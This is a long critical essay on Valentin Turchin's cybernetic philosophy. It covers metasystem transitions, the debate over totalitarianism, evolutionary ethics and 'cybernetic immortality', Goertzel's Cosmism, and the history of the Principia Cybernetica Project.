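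Consensus is essential to the proposal. Suppose groups instead decided by a vote of six out of ten. A faction that wanted to choose the president would need six members of the top group, six in each of the groups that sent those members, and so on down the levels. With ten levels, it would need only 0.6^10 of the population, or about 0.6 per cent, if its supporters were in the right places. Consensus prevents this because any one member can block a choice, but that also means one member can paralyse a group.

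The Soviet Union had also begun with a pyramid of councils. Until 1936, local soviets sent delegates to congresses, which sent delegates to higher congresses, and voters had a formal right of recall. But the Communist Party filled each level with its own people. Turchin's groups would differ because their members would know one another well. It is doubtful that friendship at the bottom would be enough to keep an organized party out at the top, particularly in a country where people were still afraid.

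### What a cell gives up

Turchin argues that integration need not destroy freedom, and he cites cells as a precedent. When cells join into a body, they still exchange matter with their surroundings and reproduce by division, and these activities keep the organism alive. He calls the creative act of free will the "biological" function of a human being, so in his view an integrated society should preserve it as the foundation of everything new.

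But cells give up much more in a body than this comparison suggests. A free-living cell can have descendants without end, while in most animals the lineages of all cells except the germ cells, which make eggs and sperm, die with the body. Some cells also lose the functions that Turchin lists. Most human nerve cells never divide after they form, and red blood cells discard their nucleus and with it nearly all their genes.

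Bodies also make many of their cells kill themselves. In a human embryo, cells between the fingers die so that the fingers separate. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* produces 1,090 cells, not counting germ cells, and 131 of them always die during development. If a state treated its citizens this way, Turchin would call it totalitarian.

Joining has also been much easier for cells than specializing. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1995) cite a survey by the biologist Leo Buss of 23 groups of single-celled organisms. Seventeen of the groups have multicellular relatives, but only three lines (plants, fungi and animals) developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. Heylighen and Campbell explain that specialized cells stopped competing as independent lineages partly because all the cells of a body have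 the same chromosomal genes. When a skin cell dies without descendants, the germ cells still pass on those genes. People in a society differ genetically, and they have plans and attachments that no relative can carry on for them.

A defender of Turchin can say that he meant something narrower, that a nerve cell still sends signals and the body depends on them. But the comparison then shows only that a whole preserves the functions it uses, in the parts where it uses them. Turchin expected only a minority of people to work in science, and observed that the brain, too, is only a small part of the body. A society on this model might protect the creativity of a small elite and let everyone else lose theirs, as muscle cells have lost the ability to become anything else. His own account of how cells specialize supports this conclusion.

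A lichen would be a better model for what Turchin wanted. It is a partnership between a fungus and an alga in which each supplies what the other cannot produce, and neither has become an organ of the other. But a lichen has no controller above the two partners, so it shows cooperation without the new level of control that his theory requires.

### The charge of totalitarianism

In the autumn of 1989, Turchin and Joslyn announced the Principia Cybernetica Project on CYBSYS-L, an electronic mailing list for systems scientists, and posted their *Cybernetic Manifesto* there. The debate became heated. According to *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica*, a 1993 page by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, the most outspoken critic was the computer scientist Joseph Goguen. He took words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous totalitarian ideology, and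 he also objected to the project's search for consensus.

Turchin and Joslyn answered that freedom is essential to their philosophy, that a metasystem transition increases the freedom of the system, and that readers should take their terms in an abstract, technical sense. Heylighen and Joslyn add that the dispute taught them to express their ideas more carefully. This summary comes from the project itself, and Joslyn took part in the dispute.

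Goguen's reading was plainly wrong as a charge against Turchin personally, since Turchin had written a book against totalitarianism and lost his career in the Soviet Union for his politics. The reply about technical terms is weaker, because "control" in cybernetics doesn't imply political power but doesn't exclude it either. A censor who constrains what writers publish in order to maintain an official view exercises control in the technical sense.

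A metasystem transition increases the freedom of the system, but this does little to answer Goguen, who was worried about the freedom of its parts. An army can do many things that the same number of unorganized people can't, though each soldier has less choice than before. Nobody minds this when the parts are cells, but the theory needs a separate rule for when they are people. Turchin supplied one by insisting that creative freedom must survive integration, but he did not derive it from the definition of a metasystem transition, which a well-run dictatorship also satisfies.

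### Feedback without freedom

Heylighen tried to derive the protection of freedom from cybernetics. In *The superorganism*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page from March 2000, he replies to people who see a disguised dictatorship in the idea of society as a single living system. Turchin explained totalitarian states by a common need for unity, but Heylighen attributes them to selfish rulers who want to keep their power and privileges, as in ancient empires. He also expects global integration to restrain the powerful, because interdependent organizations find it harder to dominate one another.

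His main argument is that Soviet rule lacked feedback. Planners in Moscow sent orders down, paid little attention to the results, and could not work out how many left shoes the population needed. He then uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that if a society's chances of survival depend on how many different responses it has, it should let its members make their own decisions and encourage them to differ. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently when some ants leave the paths others laid. A collective in which everyone thinks alike, such as the Borg in the television series *Star Trek*, would be very inefficient.

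This explains why Soviet planning worked badly, although the Soviet state collected a lot of information, from factory reports to police accounts of the public mood. Much of it was unreliable because the people who reported it had reasons to please their superiors. But modern governments have found ways to get better information without allowing much political freedom.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might lead people to gather in the streets, even posts that supported the government. The rulers can thus learn where officials are failing without letting the critics organize. China also has markets, so factories can use prices to decide how many shoes to make. Singapore, which is much freer than the Soviet Union was, has had the same governing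 party since 1959 and restricts public protest. In 1985 its government set up an office called the Feedback Unit to collect citizens' opinions.

Good feedback helps a government reach whatever goals it has, just as a thermostat holds any temperature it is set to. Political freedom matters for a different reason, because it lets citizens change the goals and replace the people who set them. Turchin, who demanded that no control structure be final, came closer to this view than Heylighen did.

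Ashby's law of requisite variety can also work against freedom. When a drought or an epidemic threatens a society, people who think for themselves add to the range of possible responses. But a government may see its citizens as the disturbance. Each new opinion is then one more thing for the government to deal with, and it can satisfy the law by making people more alike. Turchin's totalitarian person, whose curiosity stops where the government wants it to, causes little disturbance. The law also sets only a minimum, so it gives a society no reason to maximize the variety of its members. A moderate amount, with free choice of jobs and goods but no choice of government, might be enough.

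Heylighen could still argue that unfree governments are the worst informed about their own mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't guarantee that such states will fail or become free. Heylighen also relied on a trend toward more freedom and democracy, but Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries every year, has since reported a worldwide decline in freedom for each year from 2006 to 2024.

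### Competition among the cooperators

Turchin and Goguen assumed that people could become closely integrated, but Heylighen and Campbell doubted it. They placed themselves between Turchin, who saw society as a super-being, and the American control theorist William Powers, who denied that control exists at the social level. Powers argued that a control system needs a goal, a sensor, a way to compare the sensor's reading with the goal, and a means of acting, and that only individuals have all of these. Heylighen and Campbell defined social control more loosely, as any constraint that makes people act more for the benefit of their group than they otherwise would.

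Such a constraint is needed because similar individuals compete. Trees in a forest all need light, so each one that grows taller shades its neighbours, which must then grow taller too or lose light. They all end up taller and more likely to fall in a storm, but get no more light than before. Cooperation would avoid this waste, but it is unstable because those who take the benefits without contributing do best. Everyone gains from public transport, for example, but those who ride without paying gain most.

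Ant colonies mostly escape the problem because the workers do not reproduce. They keep one another from reproducing by spreading a chemical from the queen and eating eggs that other workers lay. People have their own children and their own interests, but they share a culture. Heylighen and Campbell draw on a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which learners tend to adopt the majority view around them. Beliefs then become similar within a group and different between groups, and groups with beliefs that encourage cooperation tend to replace the others. This cooperation comes with hostility to outsiders. Heylighen and Campbell also think people probably have an innate fear of being cast out, which would help to explain the need for unity that Turchin merely asserted.

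For this reason, they consider social transitions fundamentally different from most others in Turchin's sequence. Nerve cells that come under a new controller already belong to one organism, and they survive or die with it. People begin as rivals, and remain rivals after they have joined. Four kinds of control limit the damage:

| Control | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | Members of a small group punish or shun those who break its rules | Large groups, where people do not know one another |
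| Internalized restraint | People obey a rule because they believe in it, for instance because they expect reward or punishment after death | Large societies, where beliefs diverge |
| Legal control | A specialized body makes rules and enforces them | Loopholes, the cost of enforcement, and officials who serve themselves |
| Markets | Prices limit what each buyer or seller can demand | Booms and busts, and fraud where no law enforces contracts |

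The Soviet state tried to run a whole economy with law and ideology and very little market, and Heylighen and Campbell conclude that central planning posed an impossible computing problem. They also argue that people at the top of any organization can take so much for themselves because a coordinator is so useful that the group still comes out ahead. In experiments that began in the 1950s, five people each held a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand among them. Groups in which everyone communicated through one central person did better than groups in which everyone could talk to everyone, and much better than groups arranged in a circle. This was true even when the least able member was in the centre. Groups with all channels open also drifted toward using a central person.

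Senior Soviet officials exploited their position. They had special shops that sold Western goods at low prices, and their children had an advantage in university admission. Ordinary workers knew this, lost faith in the official ideal of equality, and looked after themselves. Turchin thought totalitarianism produced selfish individualists by stifling people. This explanation adds another mechanism to his cycle, in which people see selfishness at the top and become selfish themselves. Heylighen and Campbell apply the argument beyond the Soviet Union, and also treat as parasitic the pay of American chief executives, reputedly about 200 times that of the lowest-paid worker.

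Heylighen and Campbell's analysis also applies to the pyramid of small groups in *The Inertia of Fear*. People who know one another well are good at noticing who cheats, so Turchin was right to see this as a strength of small groups. But workers in close groups often use this knowledge to protect one another. In Soviet and American factories, they covered up for colleagues who did bad work and felt they were acting morally, because they saw customers, other departments and distant managers as outsiders. A council of ten friends may treat the people who sent them the same way. Heylighen and Campbell suggest making a whole work group responsible for its faults, as some Japanese factories did, so that loyalty to colleagues becomes a reason to do the work well.

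The difficulty is greater at the scale of the whole world. Groups learn to cooperate partly because those that fail to lose to others, but humanity has no rival world to compete with. Cooperation within groups is also strongest when outsiders threaten them, and insecure leaders can invent such threats. Heylighen and Campbell were therefore sceptical of Turchin's prediction that nations would inevitably join under one government. They still thought that designing a world government that could right injustices without war should be the highest priority, though they said nobody had yet found a reliable way to stop leaders from abusing their positions.

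## Evolutionary ethics and cybernetic immortality

Turchin wanted people to join into larger systems without losing their creative freedom, but the definition of a metasystem transition gives no reason to want this. He offered one in the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, where he combined the scientific picture of evolution with an act of will to argue for a highest good. Some twenty years later, he and Joslyn used similar reasoning to predict that a small part of humanity would become immortal and control the universe.

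### The argument for a highest good

According to Turchin, people at first took what was good as given, either by their instincts or by the norms of their society. Critical thinking ended this. Once people notice that upbringing and reflection can change what they want, they have to ask what they should want, and they cannot deduce the answer, because a goal follows only from another goal. His own answer has six steps:

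1. Science can say what exists, what will happen if someone does a certain thing, and what to do in order to get a certain result. It cannot say what to do without an "if" or an "in order that". Nobody can choose a train by studying the timetable without knowing where to go.
2. Evolution has a direction, toward more complex organization. Ethical teachings whose goals oppose this direction, or have nothing to do with it, disappear and leave no trace.
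3. People know that they will die, and they want not to perish. (This is the act of will.)
4. Nobody with a scientific worldview can believe in an immortal soul. The remaining way to last is to contribute something that later stages of evolution build on, and only constructive contributions last.
5. The highest good is therefore a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe.
6. Most traditional values follow from this principle. People should cast aside those that conflict with it, as ruthlessly as they suppress animal instincts.

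Turchin states openly that step 3 is a choice. After step 2 he asks why anyone should care about the plan of evolution, and answers that the "will to immortality" makes people care. No knowledge or logic can force this will on a person who lacks it.

This helps him answer the charge that he commits the naturalistic fallacy, which the project's members define as the mistaken belief that evolution determines human values. He advises people on what to do if they want to last. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006) defends a related position, that the arguments known by this name do not refute an ethics in the tradition of Hume and Darwin.

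But such advice applies only to people who have the desire, and only while they want nothing else more. A parent who gives up a lasting achievement to look after a sick child has not misunderstood evolution. Step 5 turns a common desire into the highest one, and step 6 lets it override all others. Turchin does not point out that both steps require a second act of will.

### Survival, construction and direction

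The survival of a teaching doesn't make it good. Societies accepted slavery for thousands of years. The Shakers, a Christian community that flourished in nineteenth-century America, taught pacifism and the equality of men and women. Only a handful remain because they were celibate and eventually ran out of converts, which is not evidence against pacifism. Turchin also looks for the common denominator of ethical teachings among those that became widespread, so his sample excludes teachings that failed to spread. Buddhism is a difficult case even among widespread teachings. It has lasted about 2,500 years, but its highest goal is release from the cycle of rebirth, which is hard to describe as a contribution to the growing complexity of the universe.

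Turchin later weakened step 2. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Creative immortality*, first written in 1991, he says that the plan of evolution only separates the possible from the impossible. Nobody has shown that highly organized life is inevitable, and humanity could destroy itself and perhaps all other life. In that case, a destructive teaching could win and eliminate the better ones along with itself.

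The direction of evolution is also less certain than he assumed. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1996 that life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so even random change would raise the maximum complexity over time. Many lineages have become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their gut. On Gould's account, evolution has no plan that a person could join. *Evolution to Autonomy* reports the further objection that even a known direction of human evolution would be too vague to guide anyone's conduct.

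Turchin comes closest to defining "constructive" when he says that constructive action raises the level of organization in the world. A nuclear weapons programme does this, and so does a well-run dictatorship, at least until the decay he forecast sets in.

Destructive acts do not always vanish from the world's memory either, contrary to his claim. Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC to become famous, and people still know his name. A defender could reply that only structures count, not names, but by that standard Newton's immortality shrinks too, since Leibniz developed calculus independently and mathematics would have had it without Newton.

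### Turchin's replies

Turchin expected people to object that one person among three billion cannot matter. This objection relies on the law of large numbers, by which individual deviations cancel out. He replied that the law applies only to independent units, whereas people constantly influence each other. In a connected system a small difference can grow, as in the rhyme where a missing horseshoe nail leads to an army's defeat. He concluded that people should treat every situation as if it might be decisive.

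This answers fatalism well, but the effects of mistakes grow in the same way as those of good deeds. The blacksmith in the rhyme changed history by being careless. Turchin admits that nobody can foresee the exact results of an action, so he recommends following general principles that make good results more likely. He says the law of large numbers then guarantees a positive contribution, but he had just explained why that law fails for connected events. He also doesn't say how anyone could find out which principles work if nobody can follow the chains of events to their end.

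Another objection was that people need no highest good, because they naturally desire knowledge, beauty and justice. Turchin replied that children who grew up among animals show no such desires. In his view, the only inborn foundation of these values is the ability to control associations, which permits many ways of life without prescribing one. Such children are poor evidence, since the cases are few and badly documented. He also replied, more convincingly, that people who declare their present ideals to be natural lose any reason to improve them.

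He told readers who found his ethics too abstract to move anyone that the idea of taking part in evolution already gave meaning to many people's lives. He was willing to call an ethics built on science "fire worship", and thought the name honoured its followers, because people today owe so much to the imagination of ancestors who were fascinated by fire.

### What can survive a death

Turchin distinguished several kinds of immortality. Metaphysical immortality is the survival of the soul, including its rebirth in another body. Turchin (1991) explains in *Metaphysical immortality* that it exists only as a concept, because nothing physical takes part in it. He thought science was slowly depriving it of its force.

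Creative immortality, the kind in step 4, means that a person's deeds survive in what later generations build on them, as Aristotle's do although few people read him. Turchin knew that this might seem pale, but he wrote on Principia Cybernetica Web that it is quite real to creative people. He cited the story in which Archimedes tells a Roman soldier to kill him but spare his drawings, and conceded that it may be invented. Even if it is true, it shows that a person can care more about his work than about his life, not that he lives on in it.

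Cybernetic immortality is the survival of a person's organization after the body that carried it is gone. Turchin preferred it to keeping the present body alive, and *Biological immortality* (Turchin, 1991) gives three reasons. Ageing may be built in too deeply to switch off, a fatal accident becomes more likely the longer a person lives, and repeating the same life forever would be a nightmare. If nobody aged and accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the average life would last 2,000 years, but half the population would be dead after about 1,400. The third reason applies equally to a machine, which could also repeat itself endlessly.

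### From the book to the Manifesto

Near the end of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin predicts that people's nervous systems will one day exchange information directly. A higher system of control would then form over the joined network, and perhaps a single consciousness that could last as long as the human race. He sees no possibility of the individual personality also returning in some form. He adds that evolution does not require it, since "like the apes from which they originated, people are not worth resurrection." He allows a little hope only because science understands so little about consciousness.

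By 1989 his view of death had changed. In Principia Cybernetica's *Cybernetic Manifesto*, he and Joslyn call the loss of a human brain "an evolutionary absurdity" and put human immortality "on the agenda of Cosmic Evolution". The book discusses bringing back people who have died, whereas the Manifesto is about keeping the living from dying. Still, in the book he saw no evolutionary need to preserve individuals, and in the Manifesto he and Joslyn insist on it.

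Both texts treat the soul as a form of organization of matter. In the book, the core of a person is a set of unrepeatable creative acts, so this organization can continue in letters, in stone or in the way of life of one's descendants. Turchin narrowed what counts as survival in the Manifesto, where the soul is the highest level of a person's control hierarchy and could survive a change of the material that carries it.

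In *Memetic Evolution*, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) argue that death has become pointless. Natural selection tests genes through the bodies they build, and old bodies must die to make room for new ones. But culture evolves through memes, units such as ideas and skills that pass from person to person. The brain now produces new variations rather than being tested itself, so destroying it only wastes the knowledge it holds.

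Biologists generally reject the first half of this account. In 1952 the British biologist Peter Medawar proposed an influential alternative in which ageing need not serve a purpose. He argued that few wild animals live long enough to grow old, so selection does little to remove genes that cause harm late in life.

The second half overlooks that new ideas may also need room. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin reported in 2019 that when leading life scientists died early, outsiders published about 8 per cent more papers in those scientists' fields, and that these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This is no reason to welcome anyone's death, but Joslyn and Turchin object to death because it no longer serves evolution, so they would have to accept deaths that did.

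### Would the survivor be the same person?

The project proposed two ways to achieve cybernetic immortality. The first is to connect nervous systems to one another and to machines. *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a 1993 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, describes hybrids of brain tissue and electronics that would survive the death of any biological part. The project's editors leave open whether the result would be an individual (which they call a meta-being) or a society of individuals (a super-being).

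A super-being could survive even if its members died, just as a human body outlives most of its skin cells. A person in it would survive only if the other members or the machines had already taken over whatever made that person who they were. Joining might not even merge people into one. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads and parts of their brains connected, can reportedly each sense some of what the other sees and feels, yet they are two people with different characters.

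The second means is uploading, the transfer of a mind's organization to a computer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality* suggests a gradual route. A computer that learns by association, somewhat as a brain does, works with its user for years until it can anticipate the user's every reaction or desire. It then makes no sense to separate user and computer. When the user's body dies, the computer carries on "as if nothing had happened", and the mind survives in the non-organic part.

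But anticipating a person is different from being that person. After fifty years of marriage, a wife may know exactly what her husband is about to say, but that doesn't keep him alive. The project's own theory treats knowledge as a model that generates predictions, so a computer that predicts its user perfectly knows the user perfectly but is not the user. In Turchin's example of the besieged fortress, the commander's candle would have kept burning if someone had put out the one under the wall, but that would not mean the candle under the wall had survived.

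Another problem is that if the computer could run without its user while the user was still alive, there would be two candidates for the same person, who could disagree and go separate ways. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the continuation of memories, intentions and character is what matters in such cases, rather than identity, and that it can be a matter of degree. Parfit's view is the best defence of the proposal, but it would require more than correct predictions, because the computer would also need the user's memories, including those that never affected anything the user did in front of it.

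In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn add that immortal persons would keep changing until they differed from people today as much as people differ from viruses. Only "the defining principle of the human person" would probably stay fixed, as the principle of the gene has. But all genes share the principle of the gene, and if only what all persons share survives, no particular person has survived.

### "Human plankton"

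The Manifesto describes two directions of social integration. In width, cultures grow into a world society with a world government. In depth, individuals join physically into super-beings. Turchin and Joslyn do not expect everyone to take part in the second process, and they give three reasons:

- Life grows like a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises. Plankton and other simple organisms still make up most of the living matter on Earth, although people control the biosphere.
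- Immortality will require sacrifices, beginning with an intense effort to develop science, and the will to immortality varies greatly from person to person.
- Integration can only be free, so some people and whole communities will decline it.

They conclude that probably only a small part of humanity will integrate, and that the rest will continue as "human plankton". The integrated part will eventually control the universe, because the others will be unable to compete on a "battlefield" that spans the whole cosmos. They also argue that only immortal beings can conquer space, because those who make decisions must be rewarded for them, and people who live and die within a century would never set out for a star that only their distant descendants could reach.

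In 1993 Heylighen helped them revise the passage. The version on Principia Cybernetica Web has milder wording. It calls the cosmos an "arena" and omits the sentences saying that the rest would live on as plankton and be unable to compete. It keeps the prediction that the integrated part will control the universe, and the question of whether anyone can imagine "human plankton" crowded into rockets.

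The biology is partly wrong. People are a tiny fraction of the world's biomass, but most of it is land plants, not plankton. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that plants make up about 80 per cent and people about 0.01 per cent. The comparison also omits that larger organisms depend on plankton, which carries out nearly half of the world's photosynthesis. Turchin and Joslyn don't say that super-beings would need ordinary people for anything.

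The argument about rockets contradicts Turchin's own idea of creative immortality, according to which people work for results they will never see. Masons worked on cathedrals that took more than a century to finish. The Manifesto also offers cybernetic immortality as the source of ultimate values for a global civilization, in place of religions that are losing influence. But those religions promised eternal life to anyone who believed and obeyed, while only a few people would gain cybernetic immortality.

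### What the unintegrated could claim

Turchin and Joslyn were making a prediction, not recommending that anyone treat people as plankton, and Turchin had risked prison for other people's rights. Their ethics requires that creative freedom remain inviolable inside the super-being, but this protects only its members. People who have not integrated into it are part of its surroundings, as plankton are for people.

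People who do not integrate have some indirect protection. The Manifesto requires everyone to preserve the human species and the ecosystem. It also requires integration to be free, which would forbid forcing anyone to join, though a choice between joining and losing all influence over the future is not very free. In the book, Turchin compares evolution to a labyrinth in which humanity may already have taken a wrong turn. He therefore advises keeping as many variations as possible, so that humanity can go back. Ordinary people would be one of those variations.

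This is a good reason for super-beings to keep some ordinary people, but not to treat each of them well. Turchin says the variations may survive "in some miniature, compressed form". People can preserve plant varieties this way in a seed bank without owing anything to the plants in the fields. All these protections serve the species, the ecosystem or the future of evolution, and none gives an individual unintegrated person a claim against being harmed, moved or neglected.

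The principle of the highest good makes the gap worse, because it measures a life by its contribution to evolution. In the book, Turchin had only pity and scorn for the "Philistine" who is content with a small life and will pass "without a trace". If people matter because they create, those who create little matter less. To protect them, Turchin would have had to add a principle that people matter whether or not they contribute, but step 6 requires him to discard any principle that hinders evolution.

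### Fitness as the basic value

Heylighen started the ethics from a different point. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ethics*, he and Turchin admit that people are free to choose any goals, even suicide. But natural selection will eliminate those whose goals are incompatible with survival, so anyone who wants to avoid this has to do everything to maximize survival. *Evolutionary Values*, which Heylighen wrote with Joslyn and Turchin for the same site, makes fitness the primary value because it includes reproduction as well as survival. They first say that values can be derived from natural selection, but later deny that primary values can be derived from nature. The first claim holds only for people who have already chosen to survive.

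They connect fitness to ordinary values in two ways. The first is the Red Queen principle, which says that those who stop innovating eventually lose to competitors who continue. Survival then requires constant development, which brings Heylighen's view close to Turchin's idea of the highest good. The second is happiness. Selection shaped human feelings, so pleasure in food, safety, love and curiosity indicates that a person's evolutionary needs are being met. The greatest happiness of the greatest number is therefore largely the same as the fitness of humanity, except that fitness also includes the distant future. Pursuing fitness would rule out giving everyone opioids if the resulting bliss could not last.

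Comparing happiness in different societies shows which conditions matter, such as wealth, health, security, freedom and equality. These resemble the values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This conclusion is far more humane than the idea of human plankton, but it comes from studies of happiness and depends little on fitness.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Fitness* defines a system's fitness as the average number of instances expected at the next step or generation, divided by the present number. Snowflakes can have high fitness because new ones keep forming, although each soon melts. Finland ranked first in the World Happiness Report every year from 2018 to 2025, but Finnish women have about 1.3 children each, while a stable population needs about 2.1. Without immigration, the Finns' fitness per generation is therefore roughly 1.3/2.1, or 0.6.

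Heylighen and Turchin answer that modern society favours long lives and personal development over large families, and that people should restrain their inherited tendency to have many children. But even long-lived species have to replace themselves. Heylighen and Turchin could also say that Finland's ideas spread although its population doesn't, but that would be the fitness of memes, and a successful meme need not be good for the people who carry it. Principia Cybernetica Web lists the conflict among the survival of the individual, the society and the planet as the main unsolved problem of the approach.

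The Red Queen principle also requires competitors. A single world society with no rivals could stop developing and still survive, so fitness would give it no reason to change. Turchin regarded such a society as a trap, even if everyone in it were happy. He could condemn it based on his idea of the highest good, but Heylighen could do so based on his own only if the society became less likely to survive.

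### Goertzel's Cosmism

The ideas reached a later generation of futurists partly through Ben Goertzel, who had worked with Turchin on selling supercompilation and had written about the project in *The Principia Cybernetica Project* (Goertzel, 2000). He dedicated *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) to Turchin, who died the year Goertzel finished it, and called the death of such minds one of the "absurd horrors" that technology should abolish. Goertzel took the name "Cosmist" from Russian thinkers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who believed that space travel would perfect humanity.

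Goertzel replaces the single highest good with three main values. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, joy is the feeling of increasing unity, and choice requires individuals who decide. He does not derive these values from evolution, and he says that nobody can prove a value system correct. He avoids the doubtful step from the direction of evolution to what people should do, but he loses Turchin's reason for thinking that the values will prevail.

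Goertzel is much bolder about technology. He endorses a list of convictions, mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco, which includes the belief that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Turchin's book had ruled this out. But Goertzel treats immortality as optional, and thinks imposing it on people who don't want it would be nearly as bad as imposing death.

He also takes the problem of identity more seriously than the project did. He asks in what sense a person who changes by 1 per cent a year for a billion years would still be the same. If each year replaced a random 1 per cent of a mind, about 37 per cent of the original would remain after a century and 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. He answers that continuity is enough if the change is gradual and the mind feels that it is preserving itself throughout. A mind that changed too fast would in effect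 die and give way to another. He is less sure about a "weak" upload, built from a person's writings and videos, and considers it an inferior form because it replaces the old patterns with similar ones instead of continuing them. The computer that learns to anticipate its user seems to fall between the two cases, since it develops alongside the person but has only the information the person reveals.

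People who stay as they are fare better in Goertzel's ethics than in the Manifesto, because he values choice for everyone and rejects forcing anyone to change. But he does not rank his three values of joy, growth and choice, and he would not let "legacy humans" reduce them for others. Asked to choose, he prefers a joyful, growing and free world without humans to a static, fascist world of humans.

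He thinks such a conflict is very unlikely, because people will be too weak, compared with the minds they create, to disturb joy and growth in the universe. This should reassure the stronger minds. Those who want to remain human would need some assurance that the stronger minds will not disturb them, but Goertzel says any permanent guarantee of human well-being will be extremely hard to get.

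## The Principia Cybernetica Project and its philosophy

Turchin wanted to develop his philosophy into a complete system with many authors. In 1987 he met Joslyn, who suggested building it as a network of short texts on computers, with links between related ideas. The authors would work together by email. The World Wide Web did not exist yet; Tim Berners-Lee first proposed it in 1989.

### From a mailing list to a website

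The project began in 1989. Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project* names Turchin and Joslyn as the founders and dates their first postings on CYBSYS-L to that autumn. The *Cybernetic Manifesto* dates from October, and the general proposal, Joslyn and Turchin's *First public introduction of the Principia Cybernetica Project* (1989), went out on 23 December. Sources that date the project to 1990 probably count from that spring, when Heylighen became the third editor. The proposal also carries a 1990 copyright notice, and a journal published Turchin and Joslyn's *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)* (1990).

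Heylighen, a physicist at the Free University of Brussels who had been developing similar ideas, had answered the first postings with detailed comments on the philosophy and the plan for a network. The three editors presented the project at a congress in New York in July 1990 and held a five-day workshop in Brussels a year later. Belgian research grants followed, and from January 1994 one paid for a full-time assistant, Johan Bollen.

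The home page of Principia Cybernetica Web (1993) dates from 8 July 1993, when the Web had only about 200 servers. The editors later learned that their server was the first in Belgium. It received about 400 requests a day in 1994, nearly 8,000 in early 1998 and 28,000 in late 2000. Traffic thus grew twentyfold by early 1998 but only three and a half times in the nearly three years after that, although the editors concluded in Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest* that it was doubling every year. These figures count requests for files, so the number of readers was much smaller.

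In December 1997 a power cut destroyed the hard disk of the project's web server, and the editors' latest backup was six months old. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest 1996-98*, two readers had used a program to copy the whole site within the previous two weeks, and the editors restored it from the readers' copies.

### How the philosophy was meant to grow

The project took its name from *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell used mathematical methods to work out the foundations of mathematics. Heylighen (2000) explains in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* that the editors wanted to use cybernetic methods to work out the foundations of cybernetics. Because they thought knowledge evolves, they did not expect a finished system of proofs and designed a text that could keep changing.

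Its unit was the node, usually a page on a single concept such as feedback or truth. Each node has a named author, dates of creation and last change, a more general node above it and often more specific ones below. The editors distinguished three kinds of node. Consensus nodes state ideas that the participants share. Individual contributions develop these ideas in a similar spirit, but not everyone has to agree with every sentence. Discussion nodes contain criticism, defence or other ideas. From 1994, any reader could add a discussion node through a link at the bottom of a page, and it appeared immediately without an editor's approval.

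The editors thought of this arrangement as evolution. Contributors from different fields would supply a variety of ideas, and the best would be kept. At first the editors would do the selecting, but Heylighen hoped that programs would help. One candidate was ECHO, by the Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard, which uses people's judgements about which claims support or contradict each other to find the set of claims that fits together best. The project would then be a metasystem, with the contributors' ideas as its subsystems and the procedures for choosing and linking them as its control.

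The project was to begin by seeking agreement on the meanings of words. For example, some writers say that a message source with high entropy carries much information because its messages are hard to predict, while others equate information with order, and therefore with low entropy. The proposal called for at least a description of the conditions in which each usage arises, in the hope that one usage would eventually disappear.

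If one contributor asserted P, another denied it, and neither changed position, the site could record "P or not P", which Joslyn and Turchin called a "null consensus". The statement is true whatever P is, so both sides can accept it, but a reader learns nothing about P from it. It was also an odd choice for Turchin, who worked on constructive mathematics, where asserting "P or not P" requires a way to establish one of the two.

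### What the editors finished

In October 1994, Heylighen and Joslyn checked the project against the 13 goals in the proposal and gave it 9 points. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Progress Report* shows that they marked generously. They gave a full point for supporting bibliographical references because links made these easy, although the site had almost no lists of publications. The three goals they marked as missed were unified terminology, easy use of mathematical notation, and links that specify how two concepts are related, which would have let a computer draw inferences from the network. They gave half a point for supporting argument toward consensus, which they called "still quite far away".

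By 2000 the site had some 2,000 documents, including about 500 nodes that the editors had selected and about 500 comments from readers. Much of the rest was reference material, such as dictionary entries and whole books. The network of typed links remained a small experiment. Heylighen admitted that outsiders had written fewer nodes than the editors had hoped. Specialists usually cared about only one or two topics and got no academic credit for publishing there. People who wanted a complete world view tended to bring their own, often with little connection to science, and he complained of a high "crackpot" factor.

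The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which went online in 1995, solved the first problem by commissioning signed and refereed articles from specialists. The specialists could list the articles as publications and did not have to agree with one another.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Expandable Table of Contents*, from July 2007, still marks 67 titles as empty, meaning that their pages have no text of their own. Twenty-six of them belong to the part on social evolution, where the editors planned pages on money, slavery, capitalism, democracy, religion and the separation of powers. Another 12 cover stages and abilities of the mind, such as learning and imagination. "Control hierarchy" and "MST as the quantum of evolution" are also empty, though both are central to the theory.

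Some topics with empty pages are covered elsewhere on the site. Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*, for example, discusses play, tools and imagination at length. The missing pages on politics matter more, because Turchin's hope for integration without loss of freedom depends on how a society is organized, and the site has almost nothing on that. The page "Human Freedom" is also empty.

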